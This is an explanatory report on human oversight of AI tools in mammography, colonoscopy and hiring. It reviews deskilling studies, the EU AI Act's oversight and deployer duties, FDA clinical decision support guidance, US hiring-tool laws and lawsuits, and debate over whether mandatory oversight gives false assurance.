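People who use a tool every day may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. According to Sánchez, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies (226 of 795) in the three months before AI arrived, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

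A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients. But the study was not randomised, and the patients examined without AI after the centres introduced it may have differed from those examined before. The season or another change at the centres could also have contributed. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a decline, but three months is too short to show whether it lasts.

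A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
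|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

With AI, only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. That would do little to reassure a hospital that plans to keep its tool but worries about it breaking down. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a real decline, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Among the less experienced doctors, three did 25 or fewer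 colonoscopies in the last phase, and ordinary learning over the months could have hidden some loss of skill in the others.

Learning with AI may help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better when working independently, though the study included only six people.

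None of this research covers radiologists or recruiters. Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly test how well staff work without AI, but admits that nobody knows how often to test or how large a change would matter. British screening services could build on the tests their readers already take twice a year. A department about to introduce a tool should first record its staff's unaided scores, because it can't get that baseline later.

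### Training people to notice

Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, lists nine skills to teach trainees who will work with AI. Several apply to single cases, such as reading the image before opening the tool's output. Others help trainees notice problems over time. Pesapane wants trainees to expect tools to drift, to practise explaining in front of colleagues why they disagree with a tool, and to keep a disagreement log, with one line for each time they overrule the tool or change their mind because of it. After a year, the log would show where the tool tends to fail in their own department.

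The log takes little work to keep, but it leaves out cancers that the radiologist and the tool both missed, because nobody disagreed about them. The department should add those cases when it learns of them. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends giving radiologists regular feedback on what happened to their patients.

Pesapane also wants trainees to learn to notice when they are reading faster, because people can feel tiredness but not automation bias. For the same reason, they probably shouldn't rely on their own impressions, and reading software can record the times instead. If a radiologist's typical time on unmarked images falls from 35 seconds to 25, the radiologist may have become more efficient or may be searching less. A test set containing cancers that the tool missed would help to tell which.

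These proposals are one specialist's opinion, and no trial has tested them as a programme. The physicians who took a 20-hour AI course still followed a language model's bad advice, which is a reason for caution about training in general. Pesapane judges a course by whether it teaches trainees how to notice the tool failing in their own department before anyone else does. One way to teach this would be to test trainees on cases that include some of the tool's real mistakes, then show each trainee how often they followed the tool when it was wrong and overruled it when it was right.

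## What the law requires of oversight

From December 2027, many employers in the European Union that use AI to rank job candidates will have to train the people who oversee it and give them the authority to overrule it. Hospitals are due to have the same duties from August 2028. These duties come from the EU's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. The United States has no equivalent law. The FDA regulates medical software there, while hiring tools fall under discrimination law and various state and city rules.

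### What providers must tell deployers

The AI Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer, meaning the hospital or employer that uses the tool. The provider must write instructions for the deployer. *Article 13*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires them to state the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. They must also explain how to interpret the output, how people should oversee the tool, and what maintenance and updates it needs.

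A document would therefore give the buyer many of the answers described earlier, without the buyer having to press a salesperson. But the provider has to give results for specific groups, and information about the training and test data, only "when appropriate". The article also doesn't specify how to decide which recommendations were correct, so a provider could count agreement with past recruiters as accuracy. The buyer could object that the instructions must be complete and clear, and that an accuracy figure means little without its definition.

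Providers that build on another company's language model can answer questions only if that company gives them the information. Under Article 25, the two companies must agree in writing what information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The current wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts some free and open-source components but not general-purpose models.

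### What oversight must make possible

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the tool in a way that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples in the table don't come from the law.

| Overseers must be able to | Reading mammograms | Ranking candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves oddly | Knowing which cancers it tends to miss | Knowing which CVs it misreads |
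| Remain aware of automation bias | Searching an unmarked image fully | Reading CVs from below the cutoff |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a score of 87 isn't an 87% chance of cancer | Knowing whether a one-point gap means anything |
| Ignore, override or reverse the output | Recalling a woman with a low score | Interviewing the candidate in 63rd place |
| Intervene or stop the tool safely | Returning to two human readers | Switching off the filter and reading the applications |

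The law requires only that people can "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on AI recommendations, so a provider might argue that a warning in the manual is enough. In the European experiment with HR and banking staff, participants received such a warning but still discriminated when their tool's recommendations were discriminatory.

Article 14's opening paragraph could require more, because it says people must be able to oversee the tool "effectively". If regulators take this to mean that overseers must catch a reasonable share of the tool's mistakes, providers will have to test it with real users, on cases it gets wrong. The article doesn't prescribe such a test or set a minimum share. It requires a second person to confirm the result only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. A hospital could therefore replace double reading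 with one radiologist and a tool without breaking that rule.

Providers also control only some of the causes of automation bias. They decide when a mark appears and how a score looks, but the hospital decides how many examinations a radiologist reads in an hour.

### What hospitals and employers must do

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital or employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk tool in the workplace.

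"Support" could be the most useful word in that list, because a radiologist with three minutes per case, or a recruiter with an hour to read 200 CVs, may have training and formal authority but no time to use either. The article sets no minimum time for review and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

Deployers must keep the tool's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. A hospital could reasonably conclude that breast screening needs a much longer period, because some cancers that a radiologist missed are found only after two years. If it deleted the logs after six months, it couldn't work out whether the radiologist had followed the tool in those cases. The logs may also leave out the radiologist's first judgement, which the hospital would have to record separately.

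### Which date applies to which tool

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. Recruitment tools, which are on the Act's list of sensitive uses in Annex III, now have until 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), AI covered by the medical device rules, part of the product safety laws in Annex I, has until 2 August 2028. Device software is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, as is generally required for software that helps diagnose cancer.

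Many tools will remain exempt for longer. The Act will cover a tool already on the market by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An employer that buys a ranking tool in 2027 may therefore get none of the new protections. It isn't clear whether replacing the tool's language model would count as a significant change.

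The high-risk requirements may not apply to medical device software even in 2028. In December 2025, the Commission proposed making the medical device rules the main framework for this software. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the proposal would move devices to another part of Annex I, where the high-risk requirements apply only if the Commission adopts a further act. If legislators accept the proposal, radiologists might never get the rights to information and oversight described above under the AI Act. Separately, the Omnibus already allows the Commission to relax particular requirements where device law gives equal or better protection, and requires it to specify which ones by August 2027.

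Since February 2025, deployers of any AI system have had to take measures on their staff's AI literacy. The Omnibus reworded this duty so that deployers must support the development of AI literacy, and clarified that they don't have to guarantee a particular level. A short course might be enough to comply.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The case was about lending, but a rejected job candidate could argue that the same reasoning applies to a ranking that recruiters nearly always follow. The researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that organisations planning their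 oversight take cues from the GDPR. European data protection authorities have long advised that the person reviewing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it.

### A human reviewer does not make a tool low-risk

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it published for consultation in May, an employer can't avoid the high-risk rules by having a recruiter approve every decision. The classification depends on the tool's purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. In one of the employment examples, a tool that scores and ranks candidates is high-risk even though recruiters can review, override or add to its list, because its scores are still a primary input to the decision.

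The draft exempts some simpler tools. Software that organises CV information into a database for recruiters to search is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, and so is software that schedules interviews. A tool that looks for bias in past hiring decisions can also be exempt if it uses anonymised data and doesn't influence current decisions. But a provider can't gain an exemption by splitting a ranking tool into simpler parts. If software that reads CVs supplies information for the ranking, the European Commission would assess the two together.

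The guidelines also affect recruiters who use a general-purpose chatbot. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's obligations. An HR department that sets up a chatbot to rank applicants might therefore have to write the instructions it would otherwise have received from the provider.

These draft guidelines cover only which tools are high-risk, and the European Commission says even the final version won't be binding. The Commission plans separate guidance on how to meet the requirements. Until that is published, there is no detailed official EU definition of "effective" oversight, though Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its own guideline on Article 14.

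### Software that American doctors can check

American law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth, according to the law firm Covington (2026), is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when diagnosing or treating a patient. The FDA published new guidance on this exemption on 6 January 2026, replacing its 2022 version.

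The exemption is for programs such as those that suggest possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms and blood results. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that it excludes software that analyses medical images. Software that reads mammograms therefore cannot qualify, however well its recommendations are explained.

For those programs, the FDA recommends disclosing much of what a doctor would want to know before relying on the software, including, according to the law firm Frier Levitt, the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* warns that companies should expect the FDA to regulate their software as a device if its logic is hidden or it gives urgent instructions.

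The new guidance is less strict about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA previously expected exempt software to offer options, partly because it thought doctors were more likely to defer to one specific recommendation. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* lists enforcement discretion for single recommendations among the main changes, so the FDA may choose not to apply the device rules to software that gives them.

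The exemption depends on whether doctors can review the reasons for a recommendation, but the experiments on explanations suggest that many won't do so, or will still accept a wrong answer after reviewing them. The exemption usefully gives companies a strong incentive to show their software's reasons. But software that qualifies also avoids the FDA's review before sale, so the doctor's check matters more for it than for software the FDA has cleared.

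### New York City, California and Colorado

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. An employer must have an independent auditor compare selection rates or scores by sex and by race and ethnicity, publish a summary, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The law doesn't set a pass mark for the audit. It applies only if the tool's output replaces human judgement, outweighs every other criterion or can override a person's conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet any of these conditions.

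This definition leaves out many tools. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They couldn't tell whether the other employers were breaking the law or had no tool that it covered. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

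Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have made clear that discrimination law covers automated hiring tools. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias and what they did about the results. The state's privacy regulations separately require larger businesses to tell people, by 1 January 2027, about automated tools that make significant decisions, including hiring decisions, without enough human involvement. For a human's involvement to count, that person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

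That definition of oversight is more practical than the AI Act's because an employer can check each part. But in New York and California, an employer can avoid some duties by claiming that a person really makes the decision. Britain's ICO suspects some employers of making that claim wrongly. The EU's approach removes the incentive to make it, because human involvement doesn't change how a ranking tool is classified.

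Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required employers to assess the impact of high-risk tools and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It was due to start in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to the end of June. In 2026 they moved to replace it with a narrower law, starting in January 2027, that focuses on notice, explanations of adverse decisions and human review. Descriptions of the 2024 law are therefore an unreliable guide for employers preparing for Colorado's rules.

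### The Workday and Eightfold lawsuits

Two lawsuits could reveal more about hiring tools than any of these rules. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the company's system and was rejected every time, once in the middle of the night, less than an hour after applying.

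Workday denies discriminating and argues that its customers control their own hiring decisions, while its software compares applicants' qualifications with the job requirements. In July 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. But she allowed Mobley to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated rejecting applicants to it. In May 2025, she preliminarily allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in the period concerned. These rulings decided which claims could go ahead, not whether the software discriminates.

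To prove the age claim, the applicants need figures on how the software's recommendations affected older people, so the case could force Workday to disclose its scoring methods and rejection rates. In July 2025, the judge ordered Workday to identify customers that had switched on certain AI features. The company may also have to show what recruiters did with the recommendations, because its defence depends partly on the claim that recruiters made the decisions. But evidence in a lawsuit goes first to the other side's lawyers, often under a confidentiality order, so recruiters might never see it.

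*Kistler v. Eightfold*, which two job applicants filed in California in January 2026, could help individual candidates more directly. The applicants allege that Eightfold gathered information about job seekers and scored them from 0 to 5 on how well they matched a job, without telling them or letting them correct mistakes. They argue that these scores are consumer reports, like those that credit agencies sell, so Eightfold must follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. To win on this claim, they don't need to prove that the scores were biased. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

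If the applicants won, candidates could ask to see their files and dispute errors, and employers would have to show them the report before rejecting them because of it. This would also help recruiters, because candidates would notice mistakes that recruiters can't see in the ranked list, such as the tool failing to list SQL among a candidate's skills. Seeing the files would do less to reveal bias, because each candidate would see only their own.

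### How the fear of a lawsuit affects radiologists

The law can also influence radiologists through the threat of being sued. In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked about 1,300 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had failed in their duty of care.

When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, 50% of the jurors sided with the patient, compared with 73% when the AI had flagged it. For lung cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%. Without any AI in the story, 56% sided with the patient over the brain bleed. An AI that had made the same mistake therefore gave the radiologist little protection, but jurors were much more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had overruled an AI that was right.

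These jurors read short descriptions online, heard no expert witnesses and did not discuss the case with one another, so real verdicts may differ. But radiologists can still respond to what they fear a jury would do, as two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would.

Such caution could lead to more unnecessary recalls in screening. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, the tool wrongly flagged 994 who were healthy. If fear of being sued led radiologists to recall one in ten of these women instead of clearing them, about 99 more healthy women would have to come back for tests. By comparison, radiologists in MASAI's AI group recalled about 146 healthy women per 10,000. Patients seldom sue over an unnecessary recall, so the legal risk mainly encourages radiologists to follow flags.

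Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew how often the AI raised false alarms. The share siding with the patient fell from 73% to 49% in the brain bleed case and from 79% to 73% in the lung cancer case, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. A hospital should therefore keep its tool's positive predictive value on record, because a jury that knows 19 out of 20 flags are false alarms can better judge a radiologist who dismissed one.

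In the EU, some of the liability will shift to AI providers. A new directive treats software as a product, so patients injured by a defect can claim compensation without proving that the provider was careless. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence. The directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It doesn't cover discrimination in hiring, and a hospital could still be liable for a radiologist's mistake.

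### Whether mandatory oversight gives false assurance

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect, because they miss bad recommendations and overrule good ones. He also objected that a human check makes a flawed tool look safe enough to use. When something goes wrong, the agency and the provider can then blame the person who was supposed to catch it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

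The experiments with wrong recommendations give considerable support to Green's first objection, but oversight still has some value. Radiologists dismissed many false marks, and Jobindex's recruiters made a skewed list fairer. Oversight can also catch problems with a tool's overall behavior. For example, staff can stop a tool that suddenly flags twice as many women, even if they don't know which flags are wrong.

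A common reply to Green is that oversight fails when organisations do it badly. A hospital can measure how often its radiologists catch the tool's errors, give them more time, and make sure nobody is penalised for overruling it. The AI Act's requirements on training, authority and support broadly support these measures, and a regulator could ask for the test results. Such tests also answer part of the objection about blame. If a hospital has measured that its radiologists find only 39% of the cancers its tool misses, it can hardly claim that a radiologist who missed one was unusually careless.

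Green would accept much of this, because he wants organisations to produce evidence too. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show that its planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both before the agency goes ahead. The disagreement is mainly about tools whose oversight nobody has tested. Green would not allow them, while the AI Act's articles on oversight would, provided that the design, instructions and staff training met the requirements.

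Hospitals could meet Green's standard for a mammography tool with a set of old cases and a few days of their radiologists' time. Employers would find it much harder, because they don't know which rejected candidates would have done well. They could still test whether recruiters notice a misread CV or a missing licence. But if an employer can't show that its recruiters would notice a tool favouring one group among equally good candidates, their approval of the tool's list is no reason to believe the list is fair.
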